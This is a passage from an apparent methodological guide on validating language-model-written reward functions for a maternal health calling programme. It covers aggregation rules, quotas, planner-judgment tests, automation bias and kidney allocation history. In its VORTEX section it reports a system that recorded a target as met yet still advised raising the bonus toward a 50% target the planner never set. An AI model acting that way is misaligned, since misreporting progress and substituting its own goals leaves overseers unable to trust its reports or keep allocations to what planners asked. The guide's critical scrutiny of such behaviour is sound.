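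The utilitarian rule suits a planner who thinks a given gain is worth the same in either group. But it would rank a formula scoring (40, −10) above all three candidates, even though older women would end up worse off than before anyone prioritized them. The egalitarian rule prevents this, but it allows any loss to one group if that helps the group that is behind. It would rank (8.1, 8.1) above (30, 8), although one group loses 21.9 points and the other gains only a tenth of a point. The Nash rule avoids both extremes because it favors doubling one score only if the other falls by less than half.

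The user can also give the priorities different weights. The utilitarian rule picks A until older women's score counts 1.5 times as much as low-income women's, B between 1.5 and 2.5 times, and C above that. A user can also change the weights by accident, because each clause in the prompt gets its own score. If a planner mentions older women twice in different words, their score counts double and the rule picks B instead of A. Clauses that guard against side effects also get scores. In the fullest version of the experiment, a prompt that named one group produced four scores, only one of which was for that group.

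Measuring gains in percentages or in numbers of women also affects the trade-off. If 50 women in one group and 500 in another already listen, ten more listeners is a 20% rise in the first group and a 2% rise in the second. Adding percentages therefore favours small groups, so a planner who wants every woman to count equally should add numbers of women.

### Where the scores come from

Verma and colleagues tried two ways of scoring a candidate on each priority. In the first, the language model writes a separate formula for each priority. A simulation then measures how many points the candidate's phone list would earn under that formula, as a percentage change from the default list. In the second, quicker method, a language model reads the candidate and its outcome summary and rates it from 1 to 5 on each priority.

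The table gives average changes in engagement for the 12 two-group prompts, compared with the default objective.

| Source of the scores | Rule | Both groups combined | Worse-served group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Decision-Language Model) | None | +6.2% | −5.3% |
| Simulation | Utilitarian | +21.5% | +2.2% |
| Simulation | Nash | +20.6% | +2.1% |
| Simulation | Egalitarian | +11.5% | +2.1% |
| Language model's ratings | Utilitarian | +8.7% | −6.5% |
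| Language model's ratings | Nash | −0.7% | −9.9% |
| Language model's ratings | Egalitarian | +8.2% | −1.6% |

Only the simulation scores left both groups better off on average. Verma and colleagues' claim that the ratings are weaker than simulation but still better than the earlier methods is only partly true on these data. With ratings, two of the three rules produced worse results for the worse-served group than the Decision-Language Model did. An explicit rule is of limited use if its input scores are unreliable.

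The egalitarian rule gave up nearly half of the combined gain but offered some protection to the worse-served group, mostly to women just outside the narrowest definition of that group. The table uses the narrowest definition, which covers only women in the most extreme bracket of age, income or education. By that measure, the egalitarian rule surprisingly did no better for the group it is supposed to protect. With the two most extreme brackets included, the group gained 0.3% under the egalitarian rule and lost 1.2% under the utilitarian rule. With three brackets, it lost 2.0% under the egalitarian rule and 4.4% under the utilitarian rule.

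Verma and colleagues prove a limit on how much a programme can lose by relying on noisy scores. The limit applies when every reported score lies between α times the true score and the true score divided by α, where α is at most 1. The relative regret, which is the share of the best achievable result that the programme loses, is then at most 1 − α². If α is 0.9, the programme loses at most 19% of the best achievable result.

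Suppose the best candidate is truly worth 100 but gets a reported score of 90, the lowest the error allows. A candidate truly worth 81 could also get 90, because 81/0.9 = 90. The rule might then pick the one worth 81, and the programme would lose 19% of the best candidate's value.

The proof assumes that all true scores are positive and that every score for every candidate stays within the error limit. The simulation scores can break the first assumption, because a percentage change is negative whenever a group does worse than under the default. The Nash rule can then rank a formula that harms both groups above one that helps both. For example, a formula scoring (−5, −6) has a product of 30 and beats one scoring (4, 5), which has a product of 20.

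Multiplying ratios to the default solves this, because 0.95 × 0.94 is less than 1.04 × 1.05. But it also changes the winner in the earlier example. Candidate A now scores 1.20 × 1.02 = 1.224, ahead of B at 1.208 and C at 1.177, so the Nash rule selects the same candidate as the utilitarian rule. For small changes, multiplying ratios is almost the same as adding percentage changes. If the experiments handled negative scores this way, that would explain why the two rules performed so similarly with simulation scores.

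Percentage changes also magnify errors. If a group's engagement truly rises from 100 to 104 and the simulation can be off by 2 in either direction, the measured rise could be anywhere from 2 to 6 instead of 4. That makes α 0.5, and the guarantee allows a loss of 75%.

Changing α can't correct a misread priority. In one example from Verma and colleagues, the prompt specifies a focus on "young mothers by age", but the language model's formula rewards women whose schooling ended between grades 6 and 9 and doesn't include age. If that formula were used to score the "young" priority, even perfectly precise scores could measure the wrong group. A reviewer therefore has to check the formulas used for scoring as carefully as the one that is selected.

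### Protecting the original goal

A new priority can also conflict with the programme's original goal. Two methods from the same research group are meant to protect that goal, one by keeping it in the formula and the other by guaranteeing a minimum result.

VORTEX, the method by Xiong and Tambe, leaves the existing reward in place and has the language model write only a bonus that depends on a woman's traits:

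R = existing reward + bonus(traits)

As printed in the main text, the bonus applies whether or not a woman gets a call, so it would cancel out of the comparison, like the 3 points for older women in R = s + 3 × older. In the prompt and the proof in the longer version of the paper, the bonus applies only when a health worker calls, which does change the list. However, the bonus is for the call itself, so it is as large for a woman whom calls don't help as for one who starts listening.

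Even when the formula still includes the original goal, a small change in the bonus for priority groups can greatly reduce how much of that goal the programme achieves. Suppose the invented programme scores each woman by her gain plus a bonus of b for each priority trait. At b = 0.09, women with neither trait still score highest at 0.30, and the programme engages 30 extra women. At b = 0.11, women with both traits score 0.32 and women who are only older score 0.31, so each group gets 50 calls and the programme engages only 15 extra women.

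VORTEX adjusts the bonus over several rounds. After each simulated run, it compares the results with those of the previous run, turns the difference into written advice, and adds it to the prompt. Xiong and Tambe tested this on 800 simulated mothers with 400 calls a round. VORTEX's total reward stayed fairly steady, while the Decision-Language Model's swung widely and at one point fell sharply. This is evidence for the main argument for VORTEX, that adding to a tested objective is safer than replacing it.

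The planner asked to "slightly prefer" a group such as low-income mothers, but their share of the calls rose from 22% to 75%, which is hard to reconcile with that request. The prompt that Xiong and Tambe print also contains numbers the planner never gave, including a target of 50% of calls for the favoured group. In a sample run for older mothers, the share rose from 47.6% to 53.3%. The system recorded that it had met the target but still advised increasing the bonus in the next round "to reach 50% coverage".

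Xiong and Tambe prove that VORTEX settles on the Pareto frontier if the solver finds the best possible policy, the measure of how far the calls are from the planner's preference is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped), and the written advice points in the right direction on average. The sample run casts doubt on the last condition. The proof also assumes that the language model's reading of the preference corresponds to some implicit weight between the two goals. The planner can't approve that weight because it is never written down, and the frontier includes points where almost nothing is left of the original goal. Xiong and Tambe suggest running the method again with new feedback if the planner dislikes the balance, which is sensible but depends on the planner noticing the problem.

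**A guaranteed minimum.** The Ethiopian clinic-siting method by Trabelsi and colleagues sets a minimum for coverage. Its "greedy" algorithm picks one health post at a time, choosing the one that adds the most coverage unless the language model's district plan favours another site. Two settings between 0 and 1, α and β, limit the plan's influence. For roughly the first α share of the upgrades, the algorithm follows the plan only if the best site the plan allows would reach at least β times as many new people as the best site anywhere. After that, it always follows the plan.

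In a small example from the paper, the plan puts all three upgrades in district 1, and β is 0.5. The best site there would add 4 units of coverage, and the best site in district 2 would add 10. Since 4 is less than half of 10, the first upgrade goes to district 2. The other two go to district 1 as planned and add 4 and 3, although a site that would add 8 is still available.

The two settings determine the guaranteed share of the best possible coverage, 1 − e^(−αβ):

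| α | β | Guaranteed share of best coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 39% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 22% |
| 0 | any value | 0% |

Trabelsi and colleagues expect different regions to choose different values, but the settings are easy to misread. Someone who sets α to 0.5 might expect at least half of the best coverage, but that requires α × β to be about 0.69. The guarantee is also never more than 63% of the best coverage, however little influence the language model has, because the greedy algorithm itself can't guarantee more. These are worst cases, and real plans usually do better.

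The paper's main comparison, run in three regions at α = 0, tested whether the language model improves its plan more after written feedback or after numbers alone. Written feedback produced plans that followed the advice more closely, while numbers alone produced slightly higher coverage. Trabelsi and colleagues note that both versions met the coverage guarantee, but at α = 0 even a plan that reached nobody would meet it.

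Gemini 2.5 Pro stood in for the experts, writing 20 sentences on behalf of four imaginary advisers whose demands deliberately conflict. Its scoring function then had to combine those demands into one number, so a language model again decided how to balance conflicting priorities, this time within the measure of success. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, drew up the plans.

In all three regions, coverage fell as agreement with the advice rose. Trabelsi and colleagues justify the loss by the extra knowledge a human expert brings, such as knowing that people in a certain district are in poor health. That would be a good reason if a health official had given the advice, but in the experiment a language model generated it.

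For a planner who wants protection, a floor is better than a bonus if someone sets it above zero. The simplest floor is a constraint in the planner's own terms. The record for the invented programme allows a loss of up to 3 of the 30 extra engaged women. That is enough to move 30 calls to women who are older but not low-income, 20 to women who are low-income but not older, or 15 to women who are both. Xiong and Tambe object that strict constraints can conflict and leave no valid plan, as would happen if a programme with 100 calls had to make 60 in villages and 60 in towns. But the planner would then find out about the conflict and could resolve it, whereas with bonuses the optimizer would return a list anyway.

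### When a quota misfires

A planner may use quotas, which are also constraints, to treat two groups fairly without choosing weights. But if one call can count towards both minimums, the planner may get half the priority calls they expected. Suppose the planner of the invented programme asks for "at least 30 calls to low-income and 30 to older women" and otherwise wants as many women listening as possible. The optimizer gives 30 calls to women who are both low-income and older, and the other 70 to women who are neither.

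Calling women with both traits meets the quota with the smallest loss in engagement, although these women gain least from a call. Calling a woman with both traits instead of one with neither results in 0.20 fewer engaged women on average, but it fills two places in the quota. Filling those places with two separate women results in 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25 fewer.

Small changes in the wording produce quite different lists.

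| Wording of the quota | Both traits | Low-income only | Older only | Neither | Extra women engaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 calls to each group; a call can count twice | 30 | 0 | 0 | 70 | 24 |
| 30 calls to each group; a call counts once | 0 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 22.5 |
| 3 extra listeners in each group | 0 | 20 | 15 | 65 | 25.5 |
| 20 calls each to women with both traits, low income only and older age only | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 21 |

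The third wording counts results instead of calls. It adds as many listeners among low-income and older women as the first, three in each group, and engages more women overall. But like the second, it leaves out women who are both low-income and older. If the planner is most worried about those women, the first list may be the best of the four despite its lower total. Only the fourth list reaches all three groups.

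The first list also depends on an uncertain estimate. If a call raised the chance of listening by less than 0.05 for women with both traits, instead of 0.10, it would be better to choose separate women for each trait, and all 30 of their calls would go to others. A trial that phoned 25 of these women would be too small to distinguish those two values. A planner who wants women with both traits to get calls whatever the estimate has to reserve places specifically for that group, as the fourth wording does.

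## Testing the objective against planners' own judgments

Planner-in-the-loop validation has planners decide between two particular women and compares the formula with their decisions. Planners can approve a written priority, a formula and a rule for trading one group off against another without making any such decision. The comparison can also reveal that the record is wrong, which checking the formula against the record cannot do.

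### Running the test

The procedure has six steps:

1. A reviewer draws pairs of women from the programme's records, removes their names, and describes each woman by her traits and by how much a call would raise her chance of listening.
2. Each planner decides alone which woman should get the call, or answers "no preference".
3. The planners also compare whole allocations, laid out as tables of calls and results for each group, without knowing which formula produced which table.
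4. Some pairs come back on another day, with the two women in swapped positions.
5. The reviewer locks the answers, runs the formula on the same cases and counts how often it agrees with each planner.
6. The reviewer and the planner trace every disagreement to its source.

Testing on pairs alone is not enough, because two formulas that rarely rank a pair in opposite orders can still produce very different call lists. In the invented programme, the formula with 1 point plus 1 per trait and the formula with 5 points for both traits rank the women in opposite orders in only 11% of random pairs, yet no woman gets a call under both. In many other pairs, one of the formulas produces a tie.

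To trace a disagreement, the reviewer checks which answer the planner's written record supports.

| What the record supports | Likely source | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The planner's answer | The formula | Correct the formula |
| Neither answer, or both | A gap in the statement | The planner adds a sentence |
| The formula's answer, and the planner gives the same answer as before on another day | A statement that doesn't express the planner's view, or a change of mind | The planner revises the record, with a date and a reason |
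| The formula's answer, and the planner switches to it on another day | A slip or a close call | Leave the formula alone |

The planner should also give a reason, because some disagreements are about facts. If a planner doesn't believe a call would help a particular woman, they are disputing the estimates, so changing the weights would be the wrong response.

Suppose a planner and a formula disagree on 6 of 60 pairs, an agreement rate of 90%. In three of the six, the planner reverses their choice when shown the pair again. In two, the record doesn't cover women whose age is missing. In the last, the formula starts the older group at 31 instead of 35. The agreement rate is less useful than the two problems to fix, which are the gap in the record and the formula's cut-off.

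As the repeated kidney surveys showed, a planner's own consistency limits how much agreement to expect. Of the 52 people in the larger survey who answered enough questions for Boerstler and colleagues to analyse, only 5 gave the same answer every time to all six repeated pairs. People were less consistent when their other answers implied that they gave the two patients similar priority. They also took longer when they departed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1 on one contested pair. A reviewer can therefore worry less about a disagreement when the planner hesitated and the formula scored the two women almost equally, and more when the planner answered quickly and the formula strongly favoured the woman the planner didn't choose.

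### How many cases to use

A reviewer can use random pairs to estimate how often the formula and the planner disagree. If they disagree on a fraction p of all pairs, the chance of finding no disagreement in n random pairs is (1 − p)^n. With 60 pairs, that chance falls to 5% when p reaches 4.9%. So if the planner and the formula agree on all 60, the reviewer can be 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than about 5% of all pairs. A single disagreement in the 60 raises that limit to about 7.7%.

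| Random pairs, all in agreement | Upper limit on the disagreement rate (95% confidence) | Chance of missing a difference that affects 2% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 55% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 30% |
| 150 | 2.0% | 5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.2% |

The last column matters when an error affects a small group. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 women have no recorded age, and one formula treats them as young while another treats them as older. Only about 2% of random pairs include one of these women, so a set of 60 random pairs will fail to distinguish the formulas at least 30% of the time. A reviewer who suspects the problem can instead write one pair that includes a woman with no recorded age.

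The limits in the table assume independent cases, so three planners who judge the same 60 pairs don't provide 180 cases. A repaired formula needs a new random set, because the repair was designed to fit the old one. Judging 60 new pairs would take less than ten minutes at the pace of the larger kidney survey, where people averaged 8.5 seconds on each repeated pair, though planners should probably go more slowly.

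### Choosing pairs that separate two readings

A well-chosen pair can answer a question that dozens of random pairs might not. For "prioritize low-income and older mothers", the reviewer can compare an older woman with a younger one when neither has a low income. Which woman ranks higher depends on what "and" means and on how much a call would help each of them. The table includes a third formula, which gives a weight of 1.25 to any woman with at least one of the two traits.

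| What a call adds to each woman's chance of listening | 1 plus 1 per trait | 5 for both traits, 1 otherwise | 1.25 for either trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 for both women | Older woman | No preference | Older woman |
| 0.20 for the older woman, 0.30 for the younger | Older woman (0.40 against 0.30) | Younger woman (0.30 against 0.20) | Younger woman (0.30 against 0.25) |

With the programme's real gains, in the second row, the two original readings lead to opposite choices. But a planner who picks the younger woman might mean "both traits" or "either trait" with a small bonus. The version with equal gains distinguishes the two, since any bonus for being older then favours the older woman. The reviewer should ask both versions and needs to offer a "no preference" option, because that is the answer under the "both traits" reading when gains are equal.

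Other pairs worth writing include one for each cut-off, with a woman on either side of it (such as a woman of 34 and a woman of 36), one for each kind of missing record, and one for each of the women whose places changed most in the audit. The reviewer has to keep these pairs out of the random set, because they were chosen for looking likely to cause trouble and can't be used to estimate a rate.

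A computer can also choose each question based on the planner's earlier answers. Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, tested this on policies for allocating critical-care beds to Covid-19 patients. They generated 25 policies that ranked patients by age and days waited, then simulated each one using British data from April to July 2020. People compared the policies by their results: life-years saved, overall survival, and the chances of getting a bed and of surviving in each of six age groups.

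The algorithm keeps every set of weights that fits the person's answers so far, allowing for some inconsistency. For each question it could ask next, it takes the least helpful answer the person might give, finds the policy it would then recommend, and scores that policy under the least favourable weights still possible. It then asks the question with the best guaranteed result.

Each of 193 online workers answered ten questions chosen this way and ten random ones, with half starting on each set. They then compared the two policies that their two sets of answers led to. Among the 155 who had a preference, 94 preferred the policy from the chosen questions, which is a real advantage, but 61, or two in five, preferred the policy from the random ones. Johnston and colleagues do not claim that either policy was anyone's favourite among the 25. About half the participants reported working in health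 care, and 78% were under 40, so they are a poor match for the officials who would set such a policy.

The final question is the part a health programme should copy. A formula fitted to a planner's answers will agree with those answers, so the test has to use a decision left out of the fitting.

**People's reasons show how they weigh each fact.** *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* reports interviews with 20 members of the American public about who should get a kidney. Participants first said which facts about a patient should and shouldn't count, then saw a list of possible facts and three pairs of patients. Half of them used thresholds or other uneven scales. Some counted time on the waiting list only from about five years, because the researchers had told them that people on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Others cared whether a patient had any dependents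 but not how many. A formula that adds the same points for every year of waiting would differ systematically from the judgments of people who use a threshold for waiting time, and changing the number of points wouldn't fix it. Six participants were unsure of some judgments, and some noted that more information about the patients might change their answer.

### Why planners should answer first

Planners who see the formula's answer before giving their own may agree with it just because they saw it first. Most of the evidence for this effect comes from medical diagnosis, where researchers can deliberately give wrong advice and count how many people follow it.

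*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors, all working in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training that included critically evaluating a language model's output. Each diagnosed six written cases and was free to use or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Those doctors averaged 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. The training evidently didn't protect them from being misled by the errors.

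A run of good advice can make people more likely to accept bad advice later. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct. When later ones were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. A planner who has just seen a formula give ten sensible answers could be misled by a wrong one in a similar way.

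The size of the effect varies widely. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%, then saw an AI estimate. They switched to the AI's side of that threshold in only 67 of 560 assessments, but 38 of those switches were from right to wrong and 29 were from wrong to right.

Recording an answer first doesn't stop people from abandoning it later. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, then showed them an AI system's answer with its sources and let them revise. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. In 48 decisions, the physician had been right and the system was wrong. Among these, physicians who thought none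 of the cited sources supported the system's answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought at least one did kept theirs in only 8 of 23.

These numbers are small, and the physicians rated the sources themselves, so some may have found a source convincing because they already believed the answer. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of the tidy explanations that language models give for their formulas.

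People also defer on moral questions. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, gave participants dilemmas about sacrificing one life to save several. Some first heard a recording in a synthetic voice, presented as an AI's answer. Others first heard six actors all give the same answer. The supposed AI influenced participants considerably more when it added a sentence or two of reasoning, and its influence was then comparable to the actors'. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that advice on a similar dilemma influenced people with or without an argument. The two studies disagree about how much the reasons add, but both suggest that hiding the AI's explanation would not adequately protect against deference if people still saw its answer.

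Chanda and colleagues could count how many changes of mind were improvements because their questions had right answers. A choice between two mothers has no established right answer, so nobody can tell whether a planner who switches to the formula's answer has learned something or just deferred to it. The reviewer should therefore calculate agreement from the locked answers only. A planner who wants to change an answer should give a reason that refers to the women, not the formula, and the reviewer should show the pair again later without the formula's answer.

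Programmes can also directly measure how readily planners defer to the allocations they are shown. When planners review finished allocations, the person running the review can warn them that some are wrong and mix in a few from a deliberately faulty formula. If a planner approves four of six faulty allocations, their approval of the real one is weak evidence that it matches what they meant.

### When planners disagree

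A formula can't match every planner's judgment when planners disagree. In the kidney interviews, all 20 participants judged two pairs of patients taken from the earlier surveys, and split 14 to 6 on one and 12 to 8 on the other. A formula has to pick one patient from each pair, so it could match at most 70% of participants on the first and 60% on the second. Preferences also varied in the Covid-19 study, where 128 of the 193 participants gave a series of answers that nobody else gave. That figure somewhat overstates the disagreement, because two series count as different even if only one of their ten answers differs.

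Some apparent disagreement between people arises because each person answers inconsistently. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session, then compared the models' choices on every possible pair of patients. In the larger survey, using one type of model, two sessions from the same person agreed on 80% of pairs. Models of different people, fitted to all their sessions, agreed on 73%. The figure was only 89% even for an artificial decision-maker that followed fixed rules, because 60 answers are too few to determine a model exactly. A reviewer needs the repeated pairs to tell whether two planners have different values or are both undecided.

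Results should be reported separately for each planner. An average agreement of 70% could mean that the formula matches every planner on most cases, or 14 of 20 planners on every case and the other six on none. The second situation is a policy dispute, and the person named in the record as having authority has to settle it. Averaging the answers would settle it without anyone making that decision.

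Agreement with planners also doesn't make a formula fair, because a formula that copied unfair choices would still pass a test of agreement. In the early 1960s, the Seattle doctor Belding Scribner had four dialysis machines and far more patients than they could treat. A committee of local laypeople, including a minister, a housewife and a banker, read anonymous files and chose who would be treated. In the Russell Sage Foundation's *RSF Author David G. Robinson Discusses His New Book*, Robinson, who wrote a book about kidney allocation, recounts that some reporting suggested the committee favoured men who supported families, and that it was shut down after a public backlash.

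The reviewer can also test whether the planners' choices match their stated principles. If the planners have said that a trait such as language or religion shouldn't count, some of the pairs they compare should differ only in that trait. If they consistently favor one group, the reviewer has reason to question their judgments before using them as a standard.

### Asking the people affected

The people who set priorities for a service rarely have to wait for it themselves. The reform of American kidney allocation, which took about ten years and ended in 2014, illustrates what changes when the people waiting have a say.

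The original aim was to maximize the years of life gained from the available kidneys. According to Robinson, this appealed particularly to doctors, who tended to think that one year of life saved was as good as any other. A 2008 proposal would have consistently favoured younger patients. At public meetings, people objected that strictly maximizing years of life would exclude many older patients. It would also have counted against people whose health had suffered from poor access to care. Kidney failure is three or four times as common among African Americans as among White Americans.

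Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020), a summary of a talk by Robinson, describes the next attempt, which matched a fifth of the kidneys to the youngest fifth of recipients and gave the rest to people within 15 years of the donor's age. A patient with polycystic kidney disease, an inherited condition, pointed out that this would punish people for looking after their failing kidneys, because they would need a transplant later in life and then be further down the list because of their age. The government argued that using age so explicitly broke the law against age discrimination.

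In the final compromise, as Robinson describes it in the interview, the youngest and healthiest kidneys go to the youngest and healthiest recipients, and everyone on the list has a chance of a transplant. (The summary of the talk describes the final split differently, with age-matching only for the oldest fifth of kidneys.)

The objection from the patient with polycystic disease is in effect a well-chosen test pair of two people with the same illness, one of whom delayed needing a transplant by living carefully. A committee could easily have missed this pair because the relevant difference arose before either patient joined the list.

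Public comment can also miss important problems. Stanford HAI reports that the debate about fairness between patients drew attention away from the boundaries of organ-sharing areas, although waiting times could differ by a factor of up to 20 between areas. Those boundaries became a major issue only after a New York patient who needed a lung sued in 2017. People comment on what a proposal contains, so the reviewer should also ask an open question about what is missing, as the kidney interviewers did.

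The calling programme could run a modest version of the same exercise by holding a few sessions with mothers, including some who have stopped listening to the calls. They may know that an evening call is useless when the husband has the phone, or that women understate their income at registration. Their answers should be kept separate from the planners', because the mothers don't have the same responsibility for the whole programme. But if most mothers reject a choice that every planner makes, the planners should have to explain that choice.

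### Training the translator on preferences

Planners' judgments could also train the language model that writes the reward functions, so that it makes fewer mistakes. Kim and colleagues developed a method for this called DPO-PRO. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard technique that trains a model on pairs of responses to the same request and makes the response labelled as better more likely. In DPO-PRO, each pair consists of two reward functions for the same priority.

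Ordinary DPO can become overconfident when the labels are unreliable. DPO-PRO starts from the share of judgments, q, that favoured one of the two formulas, and assumes that the true share could be somewhat different. During training it replaces q with

p̂ = q ± √(ρ × q × (1 − q)), kept between 0 and 1.

The setting ρ controls how much doubt to allow, and the sign is chosen to oppose the model's current leaning. Suppose ρ is 0.1 and 6 of 10 judgments favour formula A. If the model already leans towards A, training treats the share as about 0.45 instead of 0.6, which pulls the model back towards indifference. If 19 of 20 judgments favour A, the share drops only from 0.95 to 0.88, and the model still learns to prefer A. The model therefore learns mostly from comparisons where the judgments largely agree.

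With only one yes-or-no judgment per pair, q is 0 or 1 and the adjustment disappears. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, an earlier version of the work, that the method then becomes ordinary DPO unless someone softens the labels artificially. They suggest averaging several people's votes. But the method handles a 6-to-4 vote the same way whether ten planners were unsure or six sincerely disagreed with four, so it can treat a dispute about values as noise.

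ChatGPT 4o-mini, rather than planners, supplied the preferences in the experiment. It wrote 20 candidate formulas for each of 190 prompts, then used simulated results to compare 50 pairs per prompt ten times each, making 95,000 judgments on 9,500 pairs. At 8.5 seconds each, the same number of human judgments would take about 224 hours, and comparing two simulated programmes takes longer than comparing two patients. Kim and colleagues say that human labels would have been too costly.

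The trained models were scored against the hand-written reference formulas of Behari and colleagues. Ordinary DPO earned 5,465 points, and DPO-PRO earned between 5,531 and 5,797, depending on ρ. The Decision-Language Model, running on the much larger Gemini 2.0, earned 6,073. The trained models need less computation to run than the Decision-Language Model because they don't have to simulate the programme for every new request.

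When Kim and colleagues deliberately corrupted some of the training labels, the scores rose to 5,707 for DPO and as high as 5,905 for DPO-PRO. They suspect that the original labels were already very noisy and that the extra noise kept the models from fitting accidental patterns. This explanation is plausible, but it would also mean that the labels were a weak guide even to the reference formulas. The experiment is reasonable evidence that the method copes with poor labels, but it doesn't show whether the method's formulas reflect what health planners want.

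### Language models in the planner's place

Replacing people with language models is common in this field because it is fast and cheap. Language models produced the DPO-PRO labels and wrote the expert advice in the Ethiopian clinic study. In *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices*, Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI systems could match three invented decision-makers, Chad, Brie and Alex. Each is defined by a single number for risk tolerance (1, 0.5 or 0). A small neural network supplied the risk levels that determined their "right" choices, so a high score in such a test means that one program can predict another's output.

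In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues checked how well language models reproduce people's choices. They gave each model 14 pairs of kidney patients that people had already judged, and repeated the set 60 times. Like most people, the models generally favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers. The models were less reliable about dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer of them.

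Each model's answers also varied far less than answers from different people. Across the 14 pairs, 17.3% of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% of the models' answers. The models rarely expressed indecision, even when they could choose to flip a coin. Training on a small number of human decisions brought the models closer to people's choices and made them express more indecision, but their indecision still did not fully match the cases where people were unsure. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

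This false unanimity is a more serious problem for validation than the occasional odd preference. Ten simulated planners from one model are closer to one planner answering ten times than to ten separate planners, so their agreement would hide the disputes that the test should reveal.

Rehearsing with simulated planners is still useful because it can reveal that a question is confusing, that two formulas never differ on the chosen pairs, or that a session is too long. A reviewer can fix those problems before taking up a real planner's time, then throw the simulated answers away.

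## Deciding whether the objective is fit to use

Each check can reveal some faults but misses others, so the decision to deploy has to rest on several checks. In the table, "reliably" means a careful reviewer should find the fault nearly every time, and "sometimes" means finding it depends on the data or on somebody thinking to look. These ratings are judgments, because nobody has measured detection rates for one-line reward functions.

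| Fault | Written priority | Formula review | Automatic tests | Allocation comparison | Planner judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement has two readings | Sometimes: the form covers only common gaps | Sometimes: two translators may read it differently | Never: both readings behave consistently | Sometimes: only if someone runs both | Sometimes: only if a pair targets the gap |
| Wrong group or cut-off | Never: no formula exists yet | Reliably: the record gives the right one | Sometimes: swapping traits exposes an uninvited one | Sometimes: only if the list changes | Reliably: each cut-off has its own pair |
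| Weight of the wrong size | Never: no formula exists yet | Reliably: the reviewer compares ratios | Sometimes: only if two traits should earn the same | Sometimes: only past a threshold | Sometimes: only in close pairs |
| Reversed sign | Never: no formula exists yet | Reliably: the sign is visible | Reliably: a huge weight drives the group's calls to zero | Sometimes: the group may have no calls to lose | Reliably: one pair differs only in that trait |
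| Bonus with no effect, as in s + 3 × older | Never: no formula exists yet | Reliably: the bonus cancels on subtraction | Reliably: a huge weight moves no calls | Sometimes: a correct formula can also leave the list unchanged | Sometimes: only if the scheduler ranks the pairs |
| Dropped constraint | Never: no formula exists yet | Reliably: a line of the record has no counterpart | Sometimes: the tester must know the rule | Sometimes: only in weeks when the rule matters | Sometimes: whole lists may show it, pairs don't |
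| Wrong proxy | Sometimes: the planner names the real benefit | Sometimes: the column description may be wrong too | Never: the formula behaves consistently | Sometimes: only with a second measure | Sometimes: planners may know better than the data |
| Horizon too short | Sometimes: the planner must think that far ahead | Sometimes: only if the record gives a period | Never: the formula behaves consistently | Reliably: much longer horizons change the list | Sometimes: only if the cases show later years |
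| Side effect on an unmentioned group | Sometimes: the planner may foresee it | Never: it depends on who is in the programme | Never: it depends on who is in the programme | Reliably, for traits on record | Sometimes: whole lists may show it, pairs don't |

Reading the formula is the best way to find mistakes in translation. It is much less effective at finding the last three faults, which depend on facts about people that the formula doesn't contain. There is no reliable check for an ambiguous statement or for a wrong proxy, the fault in the American care-management score. For these two faults, a programme has to combine several partial checks.

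### What to do first, and how much is enough

Quick checks should come first because every repair to the formula makes the checks already done on it out of date. If a reviewer finds a wrong cut-off after planners have judged 60 random pairs, the planners will have to judge 60 new pairs for the repaired formula. The times below are rough estimates for a programme the size of the invented one.

| Order | Check | Effort | Minimum for low stakes | Minimum for high stakes |
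|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Written priority | An afternoon | The completed form | The form, after hearing from people affected |
| 2 | Formula review | One or two hours | Term-by-term reading by someone who didn't write the prompt | Also back-translation and an independent formula |
| 3 | Automatic tests | Minutes, once set up | The huge-weight test and the exchange test | Every test that applies |
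| 4 | Allocation comparison | A few days | Old list against new, with names in and out | All seven steps, including other proxies and horizons |
| 5 | Planner judgments | An hour or so per planner | Ten chosen pairs | Chosen pairs, 150 random pairs and whole allocations |
| 6 | Silent run | Weeks or months | Optional | Required |

The stakes depend on what happens to someone the list wrongly leaves out. A mother who doesn't get an extra phone call can still ask for one, so the left-hand minimum is reasonable. A patient who is passed over for a liver may die, so that decision calls for the stricter column. A programme should also use the stricter column if the people left out are unlikely to find out, because complaints are then unlikely to expose the mistake.

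### Setting limits before seeing results

A team should set its limits before it writes the formula, because after a month of work a 12% loss for some group can start to look tolerable. *Accelerating health system innovation* describes how the Duke Institute for Health Innovation does this with its prediction models. Clinical experts help to choose the outcome measures, and the institute sets targets relative to standard care before anyone builds a model. It also evaluates workload, such as the number of alerts per shift. A calling programme could likewise limit how many calls fall in the evening.

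For the invented programme, where women with neither trait now get all 100 calls, the limits might look like this:

- **Loss for any group:** Women with neither trait lose at most 20 calls. Women who share a phone lose none.
- **Fall in total benefit:** The programme gives up at most 3 of its 30 extra engaged women.
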